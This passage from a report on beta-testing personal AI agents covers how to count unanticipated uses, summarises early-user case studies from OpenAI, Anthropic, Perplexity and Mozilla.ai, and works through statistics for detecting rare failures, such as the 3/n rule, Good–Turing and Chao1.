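Suppose the team sorts the same tasks into six broader categories: food, plans and travel, messages, watching web pages, household money, and health. Using up food then goes with groceries, and checking bills and splitting costs go with cancellations and refunds. Only the question about Dad's pills falls outside the categories the list covers.

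The team could also group tasks more finely and count a task as expected only if it closely matches the example on the list. Sending soup to a neighbour would then be a separate use from ordering the weekly shop, and writing a condolence note would be separate from replying to a landlord. Finding a time for three cousins to meet and finding a hotel near a hospital would also be separate uses.

| Grouping | Use types | Unanticipated use types | Unanticipated tasks |
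|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Middle | 11 | 5 (45%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Fine | 17 | 11 (65%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The share of unanticipated tasks can therefore range from 5% to 55% for the same user activity. It also depends on how thorough the team's list of anticipated tasks is. One of OpenAI's published examples for dots was catching a rise in an internet bill. If the team had seen that example and added "check a bill" to its list, the middle figure would have dropped from 35% to 25%.

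A percentage like this means little unless the developer publishes the list and the rule for grouping. A sensible rule is to group two tasks together if they need the same abilities and permissions and could go wrong in similar ways. Cancelling a gym membership and checking a hospital bill both concern money, but a coarse grouping that puts them together hides the fact that the agent needs medical records only for the bill.

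### Checking the sorting

Two people should classify the same sample separately, without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they each review 200 tasks, mark 40 as unanticipated and give the same answer on 180. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds excellent. But two people who each chose 20% of the tasks at random would agree on 68% of them, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

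(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people disagreed on 20 of the 50 tasks that at least one of them marked as unanticipated, so the disagreements matter more than they first appear to. The team should discuss those 20 tasks, tighten the definitions and try again with a new sample.

Developers can also check labels against other records. Anthropic compared its labels for coding sessions with automatic records of whether the code had changed, and found changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. The developer of a personal agent could similarly check whether tasks labelled as purchases led to payments.

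### What privacy protections hide

Minimum cluster sizes protect people by removing unusual requests, but the team wants to find those requests. If the team in the 20-task example drops every use type that only one tester tried, it loses three of the five unanticipated uses, including the question about Dad's pills. Unanticipated uses then make up 27% of the remaining tasks, down from 35% of the original 20.

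The problem is worse in a beta than after release. If a developer requires 50 different accounts in each cluster, 5% of 1,000 testers must try a use before anyone at the company sees it, compared with 0.005% of a million users after release.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures limit detail and that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum sizes and the check on descriptions, allows the results to be linked to accounts and restricts them to a few authorised staff. A beta team could do something similar if testers had clearly agreed to it. But Anthropic tells the public, in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, that Clio extracts only general patterns when the company studies overall use. A developer that makes the same promise to its testers cannot then look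 for unusual individual cases.

As a middle course, a few trained staff could read summaries of single tasks without opening the emails and files behind them. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the original text but only about 1.5% of the summaries. Most of the improvement came before Clio had discarded any small clusters. But at the same rate, 280,000 summaries would still include about 4,200 with private information, and personal agents handle more sensitive material than most chatbot conversations contain.

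Stronger privacy protection makes uses harder to discover. *Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the results. To do this, it produces only keywords that several conversations share, so a request that one person makes once should not appear in the results. Clio has no such guarantee, and researchers have started to test its weaknesses. In addition to the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, *CanaryBench* (2026) provides a stress test for private information leaking into cluster summaries.

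If a developer cannot open the agent's workspace, as in Meta's planned version of Muse, it has no records to cluster. Testers who opt out of analysis leave similar gaps, and they may well be the people with the most sensitive errands. The developer could have the agent write a short summary inside the private workspace and let the tester edit it before deciding whether to share it. Many people will leave out anything embarrassing, but the developer will learn more than it would from an empty record. The developer should also report how many tasks it could not see, so that readers don't assume a use never occurred because it is missing from the records.

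### Asking people

Even a complete log contains only what people asked for. It leaves out errands that testers considered giving the agent but did themselves, and it rarely shows why they made a request. Anthropic notes in its study of coding sessions that it could not ask users whether they got what they wanted, but a beta team can ask its testers.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) reports interviews with people about letting an AI agent represent them in matters such as choosing an energy tariff. Most liked the idea, and one said, "I cannot get my head around energy tariffs". But at first they all preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, and some worried about an energy company providing it. From a log, the team could learn that a tester had approved a change of tariff, but not that she would never have connected her account if her supplier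 had made the agent.

The first interview should take place early, because people soon learn what not to ask. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) followed users of an AI assistant for six months and measured the perplexity of their requests, which is how poorly a language model could predict the wording. In the first month, new users' requests scored 30% higher than those of existing users. The gap then gradually closed, which the researchers say could be because people adapted their requests to the assistant or stopped using it. Requests with higher scores were also more likely to get unhelpful responses. If the same happens with a personal agent, a team that studies only the final weeks will see only the requests that remain, and may conclude that users never wanted anything else.

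Watching people use the agent also helps. Shome and colleagues gave 31 people representative tasks to try on two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, and found that the agents' abilities often did not match what people expected. A tester who wrongly believes the agent cannot make phone calls will never ask it to make one, and the team will find out only if somebody asks her what she thinks it can do.

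Testers could keep diaries in the weeks between interviews, spending two minutes each evening on the same two questions: what did you do today that you thought of giving to the agent, and why didn't you give it the task? Daily entries rely less on memory than an interview at the end of the test. Diaries also remind testers that the agent exists and may prompt new requests, so the team should give them to a randomly chosen half of the testers and compare how the two halves use the agent.

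The team should keep a separate list of the wishes testers express in interviews and diaries. If a tester says she would love help with her mother's care, she has described a need, but nobody yet knows whether she would trust an agent with it. The team can ask her what would have to change before she tried, then make that change for some testers and see whether requests for that kind of help appear in the log.

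## What early users turned out to do

Several AI companies have reported that people used their products in unexpected ways. These reports are the main evidence that an open-ended beta is worth running, but they mix several kinds of surprise.

Suppose a developer expects people to use its agent to watch for concert tickets. If testers have it check whether snow has closed a school, that is a new use. If the developer expected students to watch for tickets and most of the people who do are over 65, it predicted the use but was wrong about who the users would be. If it expected one tester in 50 to watch for tickets and 20 in 50 do, it was wrong only about the volume.

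A new use may need new permissions and safeguards. Unexpected users may need larger text, or a clearer explanation of which actions the agent cannot undo. An unexpected amount of use mostly affects which faults the team should fix first and how much computing power it has to buy.

Some of the best-known surprising uses come from released products. A beta test, with fewer users and less time, might not have revealed them.

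### History: before personal agents

In June 2020, OpenAI opened a private beta that let developers and researchers build applications on GPT-3, a language model. The company kept a waiting list for much of the next two years. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how people misused the model during that time.

OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion, often with misleading material. It also worried that people would write malware with Codex, then the name of a code-writing model. It designed its rules and detection systems around risks like these, but then caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

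OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to these discoveries. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading texts by hand, so the company had limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot study of longer texts suggested that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. It also built new safety tests because the existing ones often did not resemble the misuse it was seeing.

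The episode is good evidence that even a list of feared misuses written by specialists will be incomplete. It is weaker evidence about how many misuses were new. OpenAI wrote that it had failed to anticipate some and had underestimated how common others would be. It did not say which examples belonged to which group, or how many users it had checked to find those hundreds. Spam is probably easier to detect than a competent influence operation, so the cases OpenAI caught may not be typical of the misuse overall.

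OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a true beta. GPT-4V was a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. Be My Eyes, an organisation that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, used it to build Be My AI, which describes photos people take with their phones. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* reports that a small group of employees tried the tool first, in February 2023, and mentions suggesting a recipe as one possible use.

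Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested Be My AI from March to early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, roughly 1.6 each. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* gives a total of more than 19,000 testers by the start of the open beta.

Testers repeatedly told Be My Eyes that they wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. One was grateful for descriptions of family members, some of whom had died. OpenAI was wary of analysing faces because of privacy, the law and possible bias, and could make the model refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone. After hearing from the testers, it began designing safeguards to let Be My AI describe faces without naming anyone.

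The beta showed how much blind people cared about knowing what their relatives look like, and that was enough to make OpenAI work on relaxing a restriction. Somebody at one of the two organisations had surely realised that blind people might want this, but the company learned how much it mattered to them from what testers wrote, most of which a count of requests would have missed.

OpenAI also gave GPT-4V to more than 1,000 other early testers over three months. It analysed samples of their requests from July and August, looking for attempts to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In 20% of the sampled requests, people wanted a general explanation or description of an image. Looking more closely, OpenAI found questions about diagnoses, treatments and medicines, and it used the data to refine its tests and safeguards.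 Because it was already looking for medical questions, it learned more about a use it had anticipated than about new ones.

### What people tried with Operator and dots

Evidence from early users of personal agents is more anecdotal. When OpenAI released Operator as a research preview in January 2025, it suggested shopping for airline tickets, reserving restaurant tables and buying flowers, according to *We Tried OpenAI's New Agent* by Every, a newsletter that had access before the launch.

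The Decoder's *Early users put OpenAI's ChatGPT Operator to the test with real-world tasks* collected examples that American users had posted online. One person uploaded a résumé and had Operator search job listings, and it found a suitable position. A software developer used it to test programs running on his own computer. Another user asked for the contact details of 50 financial YouTubers and gave up after 20 minutes, with incorrect details for 18.

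Chris Koerner had Operator message sellers on Facebook Marketplace, offering to pick up pianos for $200, and log the messages in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's examples showed customers looking for something to buy, but Koerner used the agent to find customers by sending unsolicited offers to strangers. A developer who had planned only for restaurant bookings would have had little reason to limit how many strangers the agent could contact in an hour.

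These examples come from a released product and people who enjoy showing others what they have done with it. Nobody counted how common the uses were. The uses are known to differ only from what OpenAI showed at the launch, and companies choose launch examples because they are easy to understand and likely to work. OpenAI may have had job applications on a much longer internal list of expected uses.

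Six months later, OpenAI combined Operator with deep research, its tool for writing long reports, to make ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the new product expanded on safety controls from Operator's preview. This is evidence that the preview influenced later safeguards, but not that job hunters or piano movers influenced which features OpenAI chose.

*OpenAI Dot怎么用？* (毕, 2026) describes a video in which the blogger Peter Yang demonstrates ten uses of dots from the pre-release test. Yang, who runs a company that depends on sponsorship, considered an audit of that income the most valuable of the ten. The dot found five problems, including a completed job that nobody had invoiced and a $10,000 discrepancy in the records for another sponsor.

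An audit like this may not be a new use, since a coarse grouping would put it with budgeting, which OpenAI named as a use when it launched dots. Peter Yang also concluded that dots were designed for work, while Muse was better suited to everyday errands such as booking flights or buying a cake. Someone who runs a business would naturally notice the business uses, and a retired tester with the same access might have come to the opposite conclusion.

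It is unclear how much early use of dots affected OpenAI's later decisions. According to Ortiz, the company said it opened dots to Plus subscribers in December because they had become more efficient to run.

### Coding agents that spread to other work

The clearest case of user behavior changing a company's plans comes from a released product. According to Anthropic's *Cowork*, the company expected developers to use Claude Code for coding. They did, but they soon began using it for "almost everything else" too. Anthropic responded by building Cowork, which lets people who do not program give Claude access to a folder on their computer. Claude can then rename and sort the files, or turn screenshots into a list of expenses.

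Anthropic first offered Cowork to Mac users on its expensive Max plan. It extended access to the Pro plan on 16 January 2026, to Team and Enterprise customers a week later and to Windows users on 10 February. It called Cowork a research preview, said it was releasing it early to learn what people would use it for, and encouraged users to try things they did not expect to work. Cowork was itself a response to one surprise, and the early release was designed to reveal more. Cowork may also have been cheap to build, since VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* reports that Claude Code wrote much of it.

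Anthropic did not say how many developers had used Claude Code for other things, or how often, so "almost everything else" could refer to what a large share of its users did or what a few enthusiastic ones did.

OpenAI designed the current Codex, its rival agent, for software development and first released it in April 2025. Johnston and colleagues compared people with personal accounts, people whose organisations had accounts, and OpenAI staff. They classed users as developers, other knowledge workers or personal users, based on what each person had mostly asked for in the past month. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, and grew fastest among non-developers.

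The change was largest inside OpenAI. In January 2026, Codex accounted for almost none of the text that the company's legal and recruiting staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT. Its share reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month. In June, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with the two products as in November 2025.

Other organisations were far behind. Codex produced 17.6% of all the text that their legal staff generated with the two products, but only 1.9% for the average legal user, because a few people used it heavily and most had not started. A developer who looked only at total volume might wrongly conclude that lawyers in general had adopted Codex.

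Software work was still the largest part of what all three groups did with Codex, so the spread of Codex to other work should not be exaggerated. OpenAI also caused some of the growth itself. During the same period it released Mac and Windows apps, opened Codex to people on its free plan, updated the app for knowledge work and ran training sessions for its staff. OpenAI may have been surprised when a lawyer first drafted a memo with Codex, but it clearly expected more lawyers to do so by the time it was training them.

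For their growth figures, Johnston and colleagues classified users by what they mostly did in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Someone who began with code and later moved to memos therefore counts as a non-developer from the start, which makes it harder to tell what people did early on.

By 2026, people had been drafting memos with ChatGPT for years. Codex mainly brought familiar uses to people for whom OpenAI had not originally designed the product. Its users also began to request larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of people with personal accounts sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. These figures are based on a model's estimates for a small sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise. A list of uses from December might still have included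 the right kinds of work in May, but with estimates of task size that were far too low.

People sometimes build the tools they want before a company offers them. In December 2024, someone published an unofficial tool that let agents use Google Calendar. Anthropic added its own four months later and OpenAI followed in August 2025, according to *How are AI agents used?*. This resembles the pattern von Hippel described in his work on lead users. A developer can therefore learn about some needs without a beta by looking at what people have already built. However, these tools, like other usage records, mostly concern programming. Software accounted for 90% of downloads in the same study.

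### What Perplexity counted

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed figures for a general-purpose agent. It covers Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, where most of the researchers worked. Perplexity said the agent could schedule meetings, edit documents, send emails, book flights and make purchases.

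Perplexity first offered Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and to selected people from a waiting list. It began admitting subscribers on its $20 plan on 13 August, university students on 3 September and everyone else on 2 October. The researchers analysed use up to 22 October, which covers the staged access and the first three weeks of general release. About half of the requests to the agent came after general release.

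The researchers took a random sample of 100,000 users and classified all their requests to the agent. Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning and research for 21%, media and entertainment for 16%, and shopping for 10%. People made 55% of their requests for personal reasons, 30% for work and 16% for education.

Coursework was the largest of the narrower categories, with 13% of requests, and help with exercises was the most common single task. Perplexity could have expected this, because it had deliberately opened Comet to students at the beginning of September, when many universities start teaching. Students made up 12.4% of Comet's users in a separate sample and sent 15.6% of the requests to the agent.

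People who work in hospitality, events and tourism were a less obvious group of early users. They made up 2.5% of all users but 3.4% of those who tried the agent, the highest adoption rate of any occupation. Travel was their most common topic. If this holds up in a larger sample, it would be a good example of people using the agent for an expected task in a job the developers might not have planned for, since a hotel worker who arranges trips for guests needs different things from a family booking one holiday.

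The 10 most common of the 90 tasks in the study accounted for 55% of requests. A careful developer could probably have predicted most of those 10, which included editing documents and searching for products. Unanticipated uses are more likely to be among the other 80 tasks, which made up 45% of requests.

The researchers wanted to describe what people did, so they built the study's categories from the requests themselves and added more when too many requests were left over. Only 3.4% of requests fell outside the main topics, but that figure doesn't show how common new uses were. To count unanticipated uses, the researchers would have needed a list of expected uses from before 9 July.

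The study also seems to show that early users are much more active than later ones:

| Access began | Share of users | Share of people who tried the agent | Share of requests to the agent | Days of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% | 106 |
| 13 August | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% | 71 |
| 2 October | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% | 21 |

The average person in the July group made nine times as many requests to the agent as the average person in the October group, but could have used it for five times as long. If everyone had started on the first day they could and kept a steady pace, the average person in the July group would have made about 1.8 times as many requests per day. The average person in the much larger August group would have made almost the same number per day as the average person in the October group.

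This calculation is rough because people joined at different times. Still, it suggests that the difference in enthusiasm was much smaller than ninefold and mostly confined to people who paid $200 a month or had joined a waiting list before launch.

Yang and colleagues found that users tended to stay with the same topic in the short term, but gradually shifted from travel and media to productivity, learning and careers. Someone who looked only at the first few requests would have overestimated the demand for travel planning.

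Perplexity began releasing an improved agent on 23 October. The researchers mention it only to explain why their data end on 22 October, so there is no sign that their findings on use led to the changes.

### When people do not know what to ask

Many people with access to an agent will not think of things to do with it. Fewer than 1% of active users with personal OpenAI accounts used Codex in the four weeks that Johnston and colleagues examined, even though OpenAI had already opened it to people on the free plan. Many of the rest probably saw it as a tool for programmers.

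Mozilla.ai gave a small group of beta testers early access to Octonous, an agent for routine work across apps such as email and Slack, to find out whether it could reduce busywork without becoming one more thing to manage. *Octonous Open Beta* reports that testers found the "blank canvas" daunting. The agent could do so many things that they often could not tell which to try first, and this made it harder for them to get into the habit of using it.

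The early users who got used to the agent tended to work out a task by talking with it, then automate the task. They liked that the agent needed their approval before sending or changing anything. But they wanted more control over what it could see and do, clearer logs of what it had done, and better ways to refine a task before automating it. They were also tired of telling it the same things about themselves.

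In response, Mozilla.ai added example tasks and personal suggestions for newcomers, a memory for preferences, and finer limits on what the agent could do in each app. Users can now edit an email or other change before approving it. The company did not publish the number of testers or say how many wanted each of these things, so it is unclear how common the complaints were. The beta is still a useful example because Mozilla.ai learned more about the conditions under which people would let an agent do familiar work than about new uses.

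Shome and colleagues found the same uncertainty, in more detail, among 31 people who tried Operator and Manus. They recruited the participants, 23 men and 8 women, through X, LinkedIn and Prolific, a site where people sign up for research studies. Most of them used chatbots often, but none had used an agent of this kind. During an hour-long video call, each participant thought aloud while trying two tasks for about 20 minutes each, then answered questions.

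The researchers chose three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They had checked that these tasks were simple enough for the agents. Participants rated the agents on a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
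| Spend $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Make slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each of these ratings came from only 9 to 13 people, and the gap on the $2,000 task could easily be due to chance. People generally managed the tasks and were impressed, even though 14 of the 31 ran into at least one error, such as a website blocking the agent.

Many early users did not know what the agent could do, how much detail it needed or what they were supposed to do while it worked. Some held back because they feared that a careless request would set off a lot of unnecessary work. Others underestimated the agent. One participant expected to supply the material for slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself.

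Some people thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first step of a longer task, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. In the records of a beta, this would look like a small task that the agent had completed. If someone wanted help planning a whole holiday but asked only about flights, the team would have no reason to suspect that she wanted more.

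The researchers assigned the tasks, so they did not test whether newcomers can come up with their own uses. The sessions also lasted only an hour, and some of the confusion would fade with practice. But the participants used chatbots often, and their tasks were chosen because the agents could do them. People with less experience who have to think of their own tasks would probably find it harder. If they make no requests, the developer should not conclude that they have no use for an agent.

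### How well the general claim holds up

The evidence looks less uniform once the cases are side by side:

| Case | Stage | Kind of surprise | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 misuse | Private beta, then a service with a waiting list | New misuses and known ones at unexpected volume, mixed together | "Hundreds" of people and groups |
| Be My AI | True beta | A foreseeable wish that mattered more than expected | Number of testers, but not of requests about faces |
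| Operator | Released preview | Possibly new uses | None |
| dots | Pre-release test | One use close to an expected one | One tester's ten examples |
| Claude Code | Released | New uses for this product | None |
| Codex | Released | Familiar uses by unexpected people, and larger tasks | Detailed |
| Comet | Staged access, then released | Cannot be determined without an earlier list | Detailed |
| Octonous | True beta | Unexpected wishes about control | None |

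Good evidence supports the modest claim that early users teach developers things they did not know. OpenAI rethought its limits on text length and its approach to describing faces, Anthropic built a new product, and Mozilla.ai redesigned its approvals. Each company attributes its decision to what people did or asked for.

There is much less evidence for the bolder claim that a beta reveals many uses nobody had imagined. None of these accounts compares people's actual uses with a list of expected uses that the company wrote beforehand. The true betas mostly revealed how people wanted familiar tasks to work. Claude Code is the best example of people finding new uses for a product, but Anthropic noticed those uses only after release, when many more people had the product.

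Betas may have been too small or too short to reveal many new uses. But companies also publish very little about them, and they choose what to publish. Anthropic described Claude Code's unexpected uses when announcing the product it had built to serve them. In its 2022 account, OpenAI argued that releasing models had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have, an argument that also justified releasing them. Mozilla.ai described its testers' complaints in a post that listed the improvements it had already made.

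Even a detailed publication can leave out a lot. Perplexity's researchers sorted people's use of Comet into 90 tasks, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, found no published safety evaluation of Comet's agent and no testing by outsiders. A company has more reason to announce that customers found clever uses for its agent than that they used it to read a partner's messages, or that nearly everyone in an eight-week test asked for things already on the list.

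## How much use is enough

Few of the companies behind these examples published enough to show how rare a use or failure their tests could detect. A team can estimate this for its own beta with a few formulas, and should do so before the beta starts, while it can still recruit more testers.

Suppose 1,000 testers each give an agent five tasks a day for 30 days, which makes 150,000 tasks. The developer then releases the agent to 10 million people, who give it 50 million tasks a day at the same rate.

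### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Let *p* be the probability that a particular failure happens in any one task, and *n* the number of tasks. The chance that one task avoids the failure is 1 − p. If the tasks are independent and *p* never changes, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the failure happens at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A one-in-a-million failure has a 14% chance (1 − 0.999999^150,000) of happening at least once during the beta. The team will probably never see it then, but after release it will happen about 50 times a day.

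| Failure rate | Chance of at least one in the beta | Expected failures per day after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | Over 99.9% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 53% | 250 |
| 1 in 1 million | 14% | 50 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.5% | 5 |

The team would need about 3 million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure. That many tasks would take 20,000 testers 30 days, or the original 1,000 testers 600 days. All widely used language models have this problem. Dorman and Gillman (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with appreciable frequency after release.

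The last column of the table is the number of tasks multiplied by *p*. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication for chatbots and finds that the gap between two models can change with the definition of "failure", so a team should settle its definition first. For example, sending the right person the same email twice might count as a failure or as a nuisance, and it probably happens much more often than emailing the wrong person.

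The formula also counts failures that nobody notices. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the team should replace *p* with p/2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, were stricter when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed that their review would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least 10 times. They also allowed for up to 10 new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one. With about 700,000 responses, the rarest misbehaviour they could count on finding had a rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. By the same standard, 150,000 tasks would be enough only for failures more common than about 1 in 7,500.

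### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the beta ends without a single case of some failure, such as a payment to the wrong person. The team can work out how high *p* could be by asking what rate would give only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately:

p = 3/n

With 150,000 tasks, the upper bound is 1 in 50,000. If the true rate were higher, the beta would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a case. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

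A failure rate of 1 in 50,000 would mean 1,000 wrong payments a day after release. Given the clean record, that is the upper limit at this level of confidence, and the true number could be zero. A best guess depends on what the team assumed about *p* before the test. If the team considered every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, its average estimate of *p* is now 1/(n + 2), which means about 333 wrong payments a day. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives 0.5/(n + 1), which means about 167 a day.

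Neither assumption uses anything the team knows about payments. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using that knowledge, and warn that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose an old payment system failed 10 times in 150,000 tasks and a safer replacement has handled 15,000 without a failure. The upper bound on the replacement's failure rate is 1 in 5,000, which looks worse than the old system's record of 1 in 15,000, so a developer who compared the two figures might keep the more dangerous system.

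### Many tasks from the same people

Testers repeat themselves. Someone who orders groceries every Monday gives the agent nearly the same task four or five times in a month, so the later orders reveal less than the first. Survey researchers correct for this kind of repetition with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of tasks per person, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's tasks are in whether they fail. When ρ is 0, two tasks from the same person are no more alike than tasks from two different people, and when it is 1, the failure happens in all of a person's tasks or in none. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective number of tasks, which the team can use as *n*.

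Each tester in the example completes 150 tasks. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.05 = 8.45, so the 150,000 tasks are equivalent to about 17,750 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean record rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 5,900.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective tasks | Upper bound if no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 60,200 | 1 in 20,100 |
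| 0.05 | 8.45 | 17,750 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 0.20 | 30.8 | 4,870 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 | 150 | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |

Because the team cannot measure ρ for a failure that has never happened, it can use the value for a more common fault, such as failed log-ins, or show the results for several values, as above. The correction is also approximate, because it treats all testers as equally active. If a few people account for much of the use, the effective number of tasks will be smaller still.

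Some failures depend entirely on a person's setup. An agent might double-book anyone whose work and family calendars use different time zones. Only those people will have the problem, and they will have it repeatedly, so the sample is 1,000 people, however many tasks they complete. If none of them has the problem, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3% of users, which is 30,000 people after release.

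The same calculation works for smaller groups. The recruitment plan described earlier includes 60 people who use a screen reader. If none of them runs into a certain fault, it could still affect up to 5% of screen-reader users.

### Estimating the uses nobody has tried

Counting uses raises a different problem, because the team does not know how many there are to find. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many insect species live in a forest from the insects in their traps. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, on the principle that most of the information about undiscovered species comes from the rarest species in the sample.

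Suppose the 150,000 tasks fall into 2,400 use types. The team also needs to know how many types appeared exactly once (*f₁*) and how many appeared exactly twice (*f₂*). Say these are 600 and 250.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the probability that the next task will be of a new type:

f₁/n = 600/150,000 = 0.4%

If you remove one task at random from the records, its type disappears only if that task was the sole example, and the chance of picking such a task is f₁/n. The next task is in almost the same position as the removed one, so the chance that its type is missing from the records is also about f₁/n.

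The Chao1 estimate gives a minimum for the total number of types, where *S* is the number already found:

S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 2,400 + 600²/(2 × 250) = 3,120

Testers have therefore not tried at least 720 types of task. These make up 23% or more of all types but only about 0.4% of tasks. After release, that 0.4% would be 200,000 tasks a day. Chao1 estimates the total number of types well only if the rarest types are about equally rare. Otherwise the true number may be much higher.

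Böhme also gives a formula for how many types a longer test would find. If *U* is the estimated number of missing types and *k* the number of extra tasks, the expected number of new types is:

U × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nU + f₁))^k]

Another 150,000 tasks would add about 407 new types, and the chance that the next task is of a new type would fall to about 0.17%. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond twice the size of their sample. Even the best methods have a theoretical limit, which is a multiple of the sample size that grows with its logarithm. For 150,000 tasks the multiple is roughly 12, so the limit is about 1.8 million tasks, which 10 million users would pass in less than an hour.

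Böhme tested these estimates with a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs to find bugs. The "species" were the different paths that the inputs took through the code. For each of six programs, the fuzzer ran ten times for 100 hours. The estimated total number of paths was soon within 10% of the final count for four programs, but the estimate could also be far too low. After six hours on OpenSSL, a library for encrypting data, the fuzzer had found 1,041 paths, or 86% of the estimated total of about 1,200. By 100 hours it had found 1,444.

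In one fuzzing run on an image library, the count of paths seemed to level off at about 2,000, then suddenly rose to 2,500. This can happen when the fuzzer finds a value that lets it reach a new part of the program. Adding payments to a personal agent could have a similar effect. The formulas assume that the probability of each type stays the same throughout the test, so the team should start a new count after any major change to the agent.

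A personal agent's records are harder to classify than a fuzzer's. A fuzzer identifies paths automatically, but people or models have to decide which of the agent's tasks belong together. Each time they mistake an example of a common type for a new type, they inflate *f₁*, the number of types seen once. If 200 of the 600 types seen once were really examples of common types, the estimated minimum number of types would drop from 3,120 to 2,520.

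Repetition distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. If only one of 1,000 testers asks the agent to check a beehive sensor, but does so on 30 mornings, the use appears 30 times and looks common. The team can avoid this by counting testers instead of tasks. Suppose 1,100 of the 2,400 types of use each came from a single tester and another 350 each came from exactly two. The minimum total is then 2,400 + 1,100²/(2 × 350), or about 4,130 types.

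### Why five testers are too few

Usability researchers have a simpler formula for how many problems a test will find. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies of software and telephone services:

Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)^i)

*N* is the total number of problems, *i* is the number of testers (or expert reviewers), and λ is the chance that any one of them reveals an average problem. In these studies λ averaged 0.31, so five testers would find about 84% of the problems. However, MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* points out that this holds only for problems affecting at least 31% of users, and that the model does not suit open-ended tasks. A use that one person in 1,000 wants has a 0.5% chance of appearing among five testers and a 63% chance among 1,000.

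The study most like a beta of a personal agent tested an office suite. On average, each tester found only about 12% of the problems (λ = 0.12). The 15 testers found 145 problems in total, 76 of which were each found by only one tester. Nielsen and Landauer's curve puts the full number of problems at 166, which implies that a sixteenth tester would find about three new ones. The Good–Turing estimate is about five (76/15).

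The curve is probably too optimistic because it uses the same λ for every problem. Testers find the problems that are easiest to find first, so those that remain are harder to find than average. Nielsen and Landauer thought that 15 people might be too few for such a broad system, and a personal agent is much broader.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A beta test with no failures can still show that some tasks came close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use this information, and gives a small beta test as an example of an evaluation that can miss rare failures.

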